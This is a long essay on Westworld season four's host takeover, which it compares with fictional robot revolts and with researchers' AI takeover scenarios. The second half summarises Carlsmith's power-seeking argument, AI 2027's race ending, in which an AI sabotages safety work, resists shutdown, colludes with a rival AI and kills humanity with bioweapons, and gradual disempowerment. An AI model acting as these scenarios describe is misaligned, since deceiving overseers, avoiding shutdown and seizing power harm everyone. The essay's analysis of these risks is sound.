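Krug raises a different worry, about where the audience's sympathy goes. In a season one scene, a man cuts Dolores open while the young William, who loves her, has to watch. Krug argues that the scene directs the viewer's pity to William rather than Dolores. Season four has some of the same bias, because it tries to make viewers feel what the hosts went through by showing injured humans, with whom they would have sympathised anyway.

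The reversal is a poor prediction of how real AI would behave. A city that mirrors the park needs rulers with human bodies, human pleasures and a grudge against humans, and the writers gave Hale's hosts all three. An AI system without these traits could still take power, but it would have no obvious reason to entertain itself by dining with people or making them waltz.

### What critics saw in it

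The A.V. Club's *Westworld unloads an ambitious season 4 finale* calls the city "a Westworld park in the inverse". In the reviewer's reading, the hosts repeat their makers' pattern of trying to build a perfect world and only producing one in their own image. An interviewer had raised this possibility with Nolan and Joy years earlier, asking in Television Academy's *Art of Darkness* whether the newly awakened androids would become as cruel as humans or evolve into something better.

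According to Post Apocalyptic Media, Hale is on the strictest loop of anyone. Her company mostly copies Delos, and her treatment of outliers copies Rehoboam's. The hosts who hunt outliers in season four are instructed not to talk to them, as Caleb was when he hunted outliers for money in season three.

The Escapist attributes the reversal more to power than to Hale's psychology. Its review is about what happens if a revolution changes nothing. In its account, New York is still open for business after the robot apocalypse, Jack credits his success to hard work, and the powerful still prey on the weak behind a more polished surface. Joy's comments to Gizmodo support this broader reading. She said the writers were interested in how history repeats itself, or at least rhymes, and in how "everybody, even humans" gets stuck in loops.

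The Escapist's earlier piece on "Generation Loss" treats Hale's brainwashing as a form of storytelling. She tells Caleb that "it's time for a new narrative", and her tower stands where the Statue of Liberty once represented a story about what America could be. The review cites the philosopher Jean Baudrillard's argument that Disneyland is presented as imaginary so that people will believe the rest of America is real. The Westworld park had a similar effect on its guests, who could go home thinking they had left the scripted world behind.

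Lisa Meinecke is more critical in *Review of Westworld, season 4* (2023), written for the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association. She discusses the series in terms of posthumanism, which questions what "human" means and why humans should be the measure of everything else. She sees Hale as a radical posthumanist who feels confined even by her host body, injures it and longs to become something without a human shape. But Meinecke thinks the series avoids more challenging ideas, such as hybrid identities that would replace the single, separate self. Hale's opponents draw their strength from friendship, family and love for their daughters, and Dolores follows the Enlightenment motto "dare to be wise". Meinecke concludes that, after years of exposing human violence, the series falls back on conventional stories "rooted in liberal humanism".

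She is largely right, partly because the role reversal is meant to make viewers care about hosts for resembling them, which keeps humans as the standard. The season could have gone further with two very different characters descended from Dolores and a man who exists in hundreds of copies. But when one of those copies finally reaches a radio, he uses it to apologize to his daughter for not being there for her.

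## Why does the hosts' rule collapse?

Hale's own enforcer brings her down on the day she tries to close the city he loves. Rebels reach the tower, but they aren't the ones who defeat her. Her rule was already failing because some humans had stopped obeying and the hosts she sent to kill them had begun to kill themselves.

### Outliers and the host suicides

The season never explains why the conditioning fails in some people. Gizmodo counts Caleb as the first outlier. He told Hale only that he had something she didn't, which Doux Reviews takes to mean a family worth fighting for. The site later suggests that outliers became more common because Christina was waking up and her characters woke with her. That could explain a recent rise, but not Caleb's resistance, which came before the city existed.

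Hale has hosts hunt outliers as a game. By the fifth episode, 38 hosts have killed themselves after meeting an outlier, according to TV Insider's *‘Westworld’: The Host in Black Questions the Nature of His Reality (RECAP)*. Hale believes they are catching something from the humans, because she sees hosts as immortal and perfectly rational and concludes that any host that chooses death must be ill. Just before she kills him, Caleb's 278th copy tells her that nobody infected the hosts and "they're just trying to get away from you."

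For a while the facts fit both theories, since a host could catch a disease from an outlier or be disturbed by talking to one. Host William's meeting with an outlier named Lindsay favours Caleb's view. She resembles the human William's late wife, and she realises that he can see the tower too. He cannot shoot her, and lets her rest her head on his shoulder until rebels shoot him and take her away. He does not kill himself, but he goes to the human William and demands to know what he is. Nothing in the scene suggests an illness. He starts to wonder about his own life after watching someone discover that hers was scripted.

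Co-creator Lisa Joy also sides with Caleb. In TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Co-Creator Lisa Joy on Dolores’ Final Game, Hopes for Season 5*, she says Hale came to see that for her kind this "wasn't a virus, but a choice". Hale's mistake mattered in practice because each hunt sent another host to meet a person who had just seen through the city.

### Hale orders the hosts to give up their bodies

Hale wants hosts to "transcend", which means moving their control units into new bodies without a human shape. Doux Reviews describes these bodies as tall, armless and faceless, with the control unit exposed inside a hollow head. Few hosts volunteer. Hale at first refuses to force them, but changes her mind two episodes later.

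In the seventh episode, "Metanoia", Hale tells the latest copy of Caleb that she will shut down the cities and put all humans into storage, so that the hosts have nothing to stay for. According to Westworld Wiki's *Metanoia*, she then sends every host a message from the tower announcing their last day in the cities. She means to go first, and is sitting in front of her new body when Maeve interrupts her. Maeve points out that Hale has kept the scars on her arm and the grief that goes with them, so she has hardly risen above being human.

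Hale had recognised that overriding another host's mind was wrong, but she abandoned that principle when the hosts made a choice she disliked. The A.V. Club's *Westworld goes back to where it all began (again)* describes Hale as isolated in a world built in her own image, which doesn't tempt most other hosts. Her order also meant that life in the city would end that day whatever the rebels did.

### Host William takes the tower

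Host William has more to lose than most hosts. He admires the city's beauty and subtlety, and he scolded the host Hope for wasting its people. Hale built him to be like the human William but better. Before she sends him after Lindsay, she tells him there may be a flaw in his programming. He replies that he has run several self-diagnostics and found none.

The copy's only other confidant is the human William, whom Hale holds prisoner in the lower levels of the Olympiad building. When the copy first asks whether he is William, the prisoner says "You'll never be me". In "Metanoia" he says instead that part of him is spreading through the copy like a cancer. He admits he would end the world if he could get out of his frame, so he has a strong motive to say whatever will provoke the copy, the one visitor who can end it for him.

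The human William believes that only survival matters. In a speech quoted in TV Obsessive's *Westworld S4E7 Metanoia* (2022), he says that nobody asks who they are or what it all means after an atomic bomb, and that "Culture doesn't survive. Cockroaches do." Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 4 Episode 7 Review* explains that he considers civilisation a shared delusion that hides from people how selfish and destructive they are. The A.V. Club notes that he takes survival of the fittest to mean survival of the cruellest. His host copy accepts this view and stabs him through the heart.

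Bernard and Maeve are attacking the tower at the same time. Maeve fights Hale hand to hand, which accidentally helps host William by keeping Hale busy. Maeve is winning when he arrives and shoots them both in the head. He goes up to the control room, where Bernard is recording a video, and shoots him too. Then he sets the tower to send a new message. *Westworld season 4, episode 7 recap* (Perry, 2022) quotes him describing one last game for "Host, human, every man, woman and child", which is to go on until only the cockroaches are left. He blows up the transmitter on his way out, which The Escapist interprets as a way to stop anyone from reversing the order.

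That same day, Christina has been trying to free people. At Olympiad, she makes the writers smash their consoles and burn their stories, sends the guards home and has one unlock every door. This lets Caleb out of his cell, and his daughter Frankie and the host Stubbs find him. But Christina has removed only the scripts, not the parasite, so people are as open to commands as before when the tones sound. She shouts at the crowd to stop fighting, but nobody does. Teddy tells her that the tones are overriding her, and that the people around her cannot see her because she is not really in their world.

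### Does the new signal command hosts as well?

Summaries of the season disagree on whether host William drives hosts as well as humans to violence. Inverse's *Freeze All Motor Functions* says he sends all humans and hosts into a "murder-frenzy". Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 4 Ending Explained* mentions only humanity, and SlashFilm's *In The Westworld Season 4 Finale, Whatever Will Be, Will Be* attributes the rage to Hale's parasites, which hosts do not carry.

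In the episodes, the signal controls only infected humans. Stubbs and the copy of Caleb, who are both hosts, are in a crowded subway tunnel with Frankie when the tones sound. Everyone freezes for a second, and then the infected people attack each other and anybody else in reach. Frankie has been shot in the leg, but Stubbs and Caleb stay calm enough to get her through a gate, and Stubbs jams it behind them.

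Other hosts stay in control of themselves too, which matters because these two could be exceptions, since Stubbs is on the rebels' side and Caleb is copied from a man who resisted. The finale opens with Rebus, a host from the park, who doesn't know why the humans have turned homicidal. He is enjoying himself and stops to brag to another host about how many "flesh bags" he has killed before a human drives an axe into his head. Elsewhere, Hale's drones calmly repair her, two hosts go after William on her orders, and Clementine makes plans to leave for the desert.

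William's line therefore describes who will be in the game, not who receives the command. Hosts have to fight because infected humans attack them, and humans far outnumber hosts.

The killing also continues after the transmitter tower is destroyed. The series does not explain why, but freeze commands in the old park lasted until somebody lifted them. If the tower's orders work the same way, destroying it made the final order permanent.

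### The end of the world

Hale is still alive when the last episode, "Que Será, Será", begins. The bullet missed her control unit, and Looper argues that a host with William's aim must have spared her on purpose. Her drones put her pearl into a stronger metal body. She has them keep her scars and her face so that William will know who killed him. But people no longer obey her voice, and she cannot get into the tower's controls. All she finds there is the video Bernard recorded for her.

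Bernard had spent decades in the Sublime simulating possible futures, and humans and hosts died out in all of them. He told Maeve this during the raid on the tower, adding that they might still save one small part of the world, and she chose to carry on. In the video, Hale hears that she made this world and that it has burned itself out, but that the next one has a chance if "she" agrees to run a test there and Hale gives her the choice.

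Hale breaks the floor under the map of the city and takes out the control unit that has been running the city's narratives. The unit is Christina, who has just worked out that she is a program in a simulated copy of New York and that she invented Maya, Emmett and her version of Teddy to wake herself up. When Hale unplugs her, the simulation goes dark.

William is already driving to the Hoover Dam to wipe the Sublime. According to TV Tropes, he cannot imagine that the hosts inside it will be any less destructive than humans. He kills the two hosts Hale sends after him and takes smart glasses from one of the bodies. The glasses let Hale appear to him as a hologram. When she accuses him of turning her world into a game, he says it already was one and he has only made it harder.

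In New York, Frankie, Caleb and Stubbs head for a boat. They stop at a pharmacy, where Caleb stitches up his daughter Frankie's leg. His hands shake because his body is failing, as the earlier copies' bodies did. Clementine kills Stubbs and demands to know where the outliers are hiding, so that she can live there herself. She is about to break Caleb's neck when Frankie shoots her. At the docks, Caleb refuses to board because he is dying and other hosts can track him. He also reminds Frankie that her real father died long ago. She escapes with Odina, another rebel.

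William reaches the dam first and sets off a failure in its systems, but Hale arrives before he can erase the servers. They shoot at each other through the tunnels until she runs out of bullets. Then she remembers a line from Bernard's video, "Reach with your left hand", and finds a pistol he hid before the raid. She shoots William, pulls out his control unit and crushes it. She stabilises the dam, uploads Christina to the Sublime and closes the door between the worlds.

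Hale then walks to the water's edge, strips off most of her skin, takes out her own pearl and crushes it too. In the TV Insider interview, Joy calls this "the epitome of grace", a choice Hale makes from strength after saving a world she will not live to see. Thirty-eight of her hosts had made the same choice, and she had called it an infection.

In the Sublime, Christina becomes Dolores again, with the blonde hair and blue dress of the first season. She says that sentient life on Earth has ended, and that a few people may last for months or even years but will also die out. But she remembers them, and she decides to run one last test of whether they can break the cycle of violence. New York falls away, the town of Sweetwater forms around her, and she says that maybe this time "we'll set ourselves free."

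### A system with one point of control

The tower was a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops a whole system, but its capture did more harm than a breakdown might have. The rebels wanted to destroy it, expecting that to free people. Host William captured it first, gave one order to everybody within its reach and then destroyed it, but this freed nobody. Hale had no way to make people safe if she lost the tower, and apparently no other machine strong enough to cancel the order.

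The narratives had a similar weakness. According to Den of Geek's explanation of the ending, the whole infrastructure of Hale's rule depended on Dolores's pearl. Christina used her position in that system to empty Olympiad and wreck the stories in one day.

One host in the control room could order everyone to do anything, including kill each other. Hale needed a check on such orders. If commands to the whole population had required the consent of two hosts, William would have had to persuade someone. A second tower would not have solved this problem, and might have given him another target.

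Hale also misjudged her deputy, the host William. As Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 4 Episode 8 Review* points out, she built him from her own code, so he is a copy of Dolores with William's personality laid over it. Hale had broken with Dolores herself, so she should have seen his betrayal coming. But her only recorded check on him was a diagnostic that he ran on himself. The result may have been accurate, because he wasn't malfunctioning. His goals had changed, and a search for faults would not detect that.

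Hale has no equal who can correct her. Her hosts' suicides and refusals to transcend are signs that something is wrong, but when Caleb tells her so, she breaks his neck. Clementine complains in the finale that even hosts have little freedom in the new world. When Hale decides to close the cities, no host can appeal or outvote her, so William can either give up the life he loves or take the tower by force. Hale first accepts criticism when she watches Bernard's video, after she has lost everything.

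### Were humans and hosts doomed anyway?

Most of the characters blame nature instead. Host William calls hosts fruit from a rotten tree. Dolores says that humans and hosts were both given intelligent life and used it to destroy themselves. Joy says they share a flaw, "a penchant for violence and for infighting".

The worldwide killing is poor evidence for this, because the people who do most of it are following an order. A day earlier, under different orders, they were going to work and eating out. Their behaviour shows what the parasite can do. Only those who were free to choose can show what humans and hosts are like, and they vary a great deal. Hope massacres a building full of people, Rebus kills for fun, and host William decides to end the world without any signal to do so. But the outliers, the only free humans left, have spent years rescuing each other, and Maeve puts off the reunion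 with her daughter that she has wanted for four seasons.

Bernard's simulations are better evidence. He tells Maeve that he knows several ways to bring down the tower but has never found a future in which the world survives. So a safer tower might not have been enough. But the series never shows what destroys everyone in the versions where host William fails, so viewers have to take the result on trust.

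The simulations also got Maeve wrong. Bernard's simulated Maeve said the real one would abandon him if she knew they could not win, though he suspected he was only hearing his own expectations. The real Maeve learned the truth and stayed. But he did predict exactly where Hale would need a gun.

Looper adds that Rehoboam, the machine from season three, had forecast a population collapse in 23 years, and calls this a perfectly timed prediction of William's war. The dates do not quite fit, since 23 years from 2053 is 2076 and the war breaks out in 2083. No one explains why the survivors must die out, even though Frankie leaves the city alive by boat and has a refuge to go to.

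Dolores doesn't treat the matter as settled either, since she is running a test. But she alone designs the test and will judge the result. The world she runs it in is stored in a single server farm powered by a dam, and if her forecast is right, there will soon be nobody to maintain the dam.

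## How does this takeover compare with other stories and with researchers' scenarios?

*Westworld* leaves its last minds on servers that may soon have nobody to maintain them. Karel Čapek's robots face a similar problem in *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". In later stories, machines rule people for very different reasons, few of which resemble Hale's. Researchers who write about AI takeover mostly expect it to happen without hatred, but their scenarios share several parts of Hale's plan, including the capture of governments and a long period in which most people notice nothing wrong.

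### Four earlier takeovers

In *R.U.R.*, a factory on an island makes artificial workers from synthetic flesh and sells them around the world as cheap labour. Helena, the director's wife, pities them, and at her request a scientist makes some of them more human. The robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then find that they cannot make more of themselves, because Helena has burned the formula. One of them tells Alquist that they had to kill and rule to be like people, and that he should read history. Host William boasts to Hale in a similar way.

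Meinecke writes in her review that Čapek's robots realise too late that they need humans to give them a purpose, and that the hosts face the same difficulty after Hale's victory. She sees the main difference in the human characters, who are helpless in the play but a match for their enemies in *Westworld*. She also reads both works as ending in the extinction of both species. Čapek's ending is more hopeful than that, because two robots fall in love and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

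In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids take over without a revolt. They arrive in a small town and offer their services to anyone who signs over their property. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they apply it so strictly that they forbid people to do anything risky. Anyone who stays unhappy gets brain surgery. Sledge, who invented the humanoids after a terrible war, tries to destroy the machine on a distant planet that controls them all. He fails, and they operate on his brain, which leaves him content. The story ends with another man pretending to be happy because he fears the same operation.

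In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Joseph Sargent's 1970 film, the US government hands control of its nuclear weapons to a computer sealed inside a mountain, to take human error out of defence. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles to get it back, then act as a single system. Engineers later try to disable the warheads in secret, and Colossus blows up two missiles in their silos. It tells the world that it will prevent war, as its makers intended, and will not tolerate interference.

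The Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999) comes closest to Hale's city. Machines that won a war long ago grow humans in pods for energy and occupy their minds with a simulation of 1999, where people go to work and suspect nothing. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, says the first version was a paradise and people's minds rejected it. He thinks humans need misery to believe that a world is real. Emmett's theory is similar when he tells Christina to write more danger and tragedy. Smith also shares Hale's disgust with humans and her longing to get away from them. But the machines he works for want electricity, and nothing in the film suggests that they would keep growing people if they had a better source.

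The humanoids and Colossus rule because their makers gave them a worthy goal without enough limits. Nobody told Hale to protect or improve humanity, so she is closer to Čapek's robots, who also revolt over who gets to be master.

### Power as a means to almost any goal

Researchers have tried to explain why an AI might seek power without any grievance. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

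1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would do for them (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40 per cent).
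4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This goes so far that it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (95 per cent).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He calls the figures subjective and highly unstable, and their main use is to show which premise a reader disputes. For example, someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can reject the third premise and accept the rest.

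The argument depends on what researchers call instrumental incentives. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more of it with money, computers and influence, and less of it if somebody switches it off. So systems with different goals might all try to gain power and keep it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear plant accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

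Carlsmith is cautious about some writers' warning that humans could end up like chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a cleverer species. He replies that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but don't control what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of how they build AI.

Hale would satisfy most of Carlsmith's premises. She plans, understands power, and disempowers almost everyone. But she seeks control over people largely for its own sake, while the kind of AI Carlsmith describes would seek it as a means to some other goal.

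### A default outcome of extinction

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the much stronger claim that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). *Book Review* explains that the claim is about superintelligence built with roughly current techniques under roughly present conditions, which the book's title leaves out. The reviewer accepts the claim after adding the word "probably".

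Their reasoning starts with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, but they neither choose nor see the goals that form inside it. Those goals can match human wishes during training and diverge once the system has new options. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people later invented sweeteners without energy. A superintelligence with strange goals would need matter and energy to pursue them. Humans would be using some of both and would lose a conflict over them.

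One of the three parts of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, a reasoning model from a fictional company called Galvanic, according to SuperSummary's outline of the book. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what the makers of a video adaptation changed. In the book, Sable works through a large set of mathematical problems and reasons in strings of numbers instead of ordinary language. The story later includes a pandemic that comes in several waves.

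*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on parables, analogies and this story where readers would expect evidence. The complaint has some force, because a story can show at most that one path to disaster is coherent, while the word "everyone" in the book's title requires that most paths lead there. But Yudkowsky and Soares also offer an argument, and researchers can test its weakest points, such as whether training gives a model the goals its developers intended.

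### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario meant to be concrete enough for others to grade. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research. OpenBrain trains its models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, and it checks their honesty mainly where answers are easy to verify. By September 2027, this training has produced Agent-4, whose goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. Agent-4 cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about those of insects.

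An older model finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, and a whistleblower leaks the findings. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and humans stay in control. In the other, known as the race ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

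Agent-5 wins over officials with good advice and ordinary lobbying, and it gets factories and weapons programmes by pointing to the threat from China. The Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. The two AIs then agree, under cover of a peace treaty, to be replaced by a single successor, Consensus-1. By 2029 most people live on a generous basic income. In 2030, to take their land, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the world's cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray.

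That last step resembles Hale's method. Her parasite also spreads before anyone knows its purpose, and then a second signal activates it. But she does this to give people orders, while Consensus-1 does it to kill them and free up space.

When it was published, *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year for these events, though its writers' median estimates were somewhat later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and preliminary data in July raised this to about 75 per cent. Also in July, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040* (2026), a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the thinking behind it is that people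 cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

By November, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. These are forecasts about what AI will be able to do and how soon. A faster timetable leaves less time to prevent the later steps of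 the race ending, but it does not make those steps any more certain.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a scenario in which no AI needs to plot anything. Its starting point is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people influence them deliberately, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they cannot serve people too badly for too long. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a world without it.

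AI could remove both. Companies that hand decisions to AI would outcompete those that insist on human oversight. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Each loss also makes the others harder to resist, since companies can spend their new wealth on changing laws and public opinion.

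Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer decide anything important. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford food, land or energy in an economy that no longer serves their needs. The researchers compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence. They also conclude that making each AI system do what its designer wants would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, because the problem comes from competition among the people and organisations that use these systems.

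*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment combine steady human decline with uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is a weak point, because a depression, a war or a political revolt against automation could break the pattern, though not necessarily in people's favour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a less steady path, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some critical event sets off the catastrophe.

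### The takeovers side by side

| Takeover | Motive | Route to power | Speed | Unity among the AIs | Fate of humans | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Westworld*, season four | Hatred and grief | Copies of officials, then a parasite and a tower | 23 years | One ruler, whose deputy turns on her | Scripted lives, then mass killing | A few outliers escape, but the last order stands |
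| *R.U.R.* | Wish to be masters | Revolt of a worldwide workforce | Years of robot sales, then a short war | United | All but one die | No |
| "With Folded Hands" | Instruction to protect people | Services that people accept | Quick, one world after another | One central machine | Safe, idle and closely watched | The inventor tries and fails |
| *Colossus* | Instruction to prevent war | Nuclear weapons that a government hands over | Very fast | Two machines join | Alive, under threat | Sabotage fails |
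| *The Matrix* | Need for energy | Victory in a war | Unclear | Mostly united, though Smith wants to leave | In pods, living in a simulation | Rebels free people a few at a time |
| Carlsmith | Power as a means to other goals | Several possible | Left open | One system or many | Permanent loss of power | No, by definition |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Strange goals that form in training | Left open; Sable's story is one example | Left open | Left open | Extinction | No |
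| *AI 2027*, race ending | Research, growth and self-preservation | Advice, lobbying, factories, then bioweapons | About three years | Rival AIs make a deal | All die | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None needed | Competition that replaces people | Gradual | No coordination needed | Anything from comfort to starvation | Effectively not |

Hale's row is the odd one out under motive. It is also the only one in which the rulers' own quarrel destroys their world.

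### Hatred, indifference and dependence

Hale wants the hosts to enjoy the humans, and she wants Caleb in particular to suffer and explain himself. An indifferent AI like Agent-4 would have no more reason to want this than a construction company has to torment the ants on a building site. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2008 when he wrote that an AI could use your atoms for something else without hating or loving you.

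Indifference could leave people worse off than hatred, though it sounds milder. Someone who hates you has to keep you in mind, and you may be able to change their opinion, as Bernard's video changes Hale's at the end. People have little to appeal to in a system that has no feelings about them. They may also get less warning. Hale stabs, shoots and gloats, whereas Agent-5 is pleasant and gives excellent advice until people can no longer stop its successor.

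Apart from the risk of an indifferent AI, people might deliberately give a powerful AI cruel aims or use an obedient one to rule over everyone else. In either case, the hatred would come from people. Hale's hatred also comes from people, in a sense, because human killers gave her a reason for it. The research gives little reason to expect her particular history, in which a machine comes to share a family's love and then wants revenge for their murder.

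Dependence is a different danger, and "With Folded Hands" describes it better than *Westworld* does. Williamson's townspeople accept the humanoids because the service is good. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to accept AI workers, advisers and companions for much the same reason, and to find it harder and harder to do without them. The humanoids follow a rule about human welfare, though they interpret it badly. In the gradual scenario, nobody needs to have given the whole system a rule, so there is no inventor who could try to rewrite it.

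Hale's New Yorkers never had the chance to depend on her willingly, but her city does raise a problem for one part of the gradual argument. If systems treat people decently because they depend on them, then the hosts, who stay in the city for human company, ought to treat humans well. They do the opposite, because their victims cannot leave or refuse. The pianist, for example, cannot stop playing. Being needed protects people only while they can withhold what others need from them, as workers do when they strike and shoppers do when they boycott a company.

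### Where the season agrees with the research

Hale's first move, capturing institutions, closely parallels what the AIs do in researchers' scenarios, but she replaces officials with copies, whereas the AIs leave them in place and make themselves indispensable. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) takes this further. After the American government tries to shut down its Agent-4, the AI leaks its own code onto the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering them technology, military strength and help in their personal careers. More than a dozen governments start to use it. The scenario refers to governments as the AI's "hosts", in the biological sense.

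This route takes fewer resources than Hale's and is harder to expose. When Hale replaces a senator with a copy, the original is missing and the copy has a control unit in its head, which is how Maeve finds out. A senator who has come to rely on an AI's advice has nothing to hide and may be acting within the law.

The season is also right that a takeover could go unnoticed. Hale has to make people physically unable to see the tower, whereas in the researchers' scenarios people could look at the evidence but would have little reason to. In the race ending, leaders and managers keep doing their jobs in what the scenario calls a charade, while prosperity convinces most people that the worriers were wrong. Jack, host William's self-satisfied dinner companion, resembles these people. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect strong economic growth to mask the shift in power.

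Rehoboam, which steered people by controlling the opportunities open to them, matches this work better than the flies do. But Rehoboam had one plan for everybody, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar loss of control with no planner.

Its chapter on culture also overlaps with the parasite. The chapter treats ideas as things that spread between human hosts, some by helping the host and some by exploiting weaknesses. Until now even a very harmful idea needed living people to carry it, which limited the damage. Ideas that AI systems can create and pass on would no longer have that limit. In the extreme case, according to the chapter, taking part in culture could become "a form of behavioral management". The Escapist's reading of the parasite as a story that people cannot think their way out of comes close to this.

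Conflict among the AIs destroys Hale's world, but in researchers' scenarios it usually ends in a bargain. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 secretly allies with a Chinese model, Deep-1 (later Deep-2). They gain influence over weapons in many countries but put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent, so they make an offer to Elara-3, the American AI that really does serve its makers. War would deprive all three of something they want, so they agree that Deep-2 will take half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter and the Earth.

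Host William, by contrast, wants the contest itself, so Hale could offer him nothing that would make him call it off. The scenarios tend to assume that AIs know what they want and can make binding agreements, which may be too simple. Kokotajlo, commenting on the 2026 scenario, says its pattern of crisis followed by a grand treaty feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs.

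The two bodies of work differ most usefully in how they treat copies. Thousands of copies of Agent-4 act as a single organisation, and an individual copy doesn't mind if someone switches it off. The copies of Dolores become different from one another once they lead separate lives, and the one in Hale's body turns against Dolores herself. Which is more realistic would depend on how much each copy learns alone and whether they share a memory, as the copies of Agent-5 do. Agent-4 does recognise that building a successor is risky for it, because it has to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. Its human makers failed to solve the same problem, and Hale also faced it with host William.

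### Would an AI keep humans alive?

Hale keeps billions of people alive to entertain the other hosts. When she decides that the hosts should give up their bodies, she plans to put the humans into storage, though her reason for keeping them is unclear. A real AI that had taken power would also have to decide whether to keep humans alive, with less sentiment than Hale, and researchers disagree about what it would do.

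People might be useful for a while. In the race ending, Agent-5 hires human workers at very good salaries to build its first robot factories, and instructs them in every detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses. It needs them only until there are enough robots. Čapek's robots had a more lasting need for people, because only a human might have recovered the formula for making robots, but they discovered this after the killing.

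An AI might also have some liking for people, left over from training. Consensus-1 scans its victims' brains and stores the copies for study or possible revival. Years later, engineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" sit in imitation offices and excitedly approve of whatever the AI does. This is the closest the scenarios come to Hale's New York, and it suggests that people should take little comfort in an AI wanting them around. Agent-4 had a drive for human approval, and creatures bred to approve satisfy it better than people would. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that humans would be unlikely to make the best pets, because an AI could probably design something with more of whatever it liked about people.

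A more hopeful argument is that an AI able to travel and build in space would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone, since the Earth is a tiny part of the universe. This is why the deal in the 2026 scenario works. Agent-4 and Deep-2 hardly care about the planet, but they leave it to humans in exchange for most of everything else, and only because Elara-3 is there to bargain and could put up a fight. Without such an ally, even a small gain might be reason enough for an AI to use the Earth too, unless it cared about people at least slightly. Whether training reliably produces that much concern is disputed.

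An AI has stronger reasons to kill people early, while the outcome is still uncertain, because they could switch it off, attack its data centres or build a rival. Later they mainly take up room and resources, which is Consensus-1's objection to them. Carlsmith avoids the issue by counting disempowerment as a catastrophe even if humanity survives, unless humanity chose to give up its say in the future.

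Killing everyone may also be harder than the race ending implies. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives extraordinary new technology to the AI and too little of it to everyone else. He thinks extinction by bioweapon would be far from certain if people had comparable tools for defence. His objection is strongest where defenders control AI systems they can trust, but in the race ending every advanced system they rely on is already working with the attacker.

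In the gradual scenario, nobody decides what happens to people. They survive as long as a basic income or the shares they own cover what they need, and they are in danger once that money stops. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy where entertainment in virtual worlds is cheap but land and energy are expensive. A person might then find a virtual world like the Sublime easier to afford than food.

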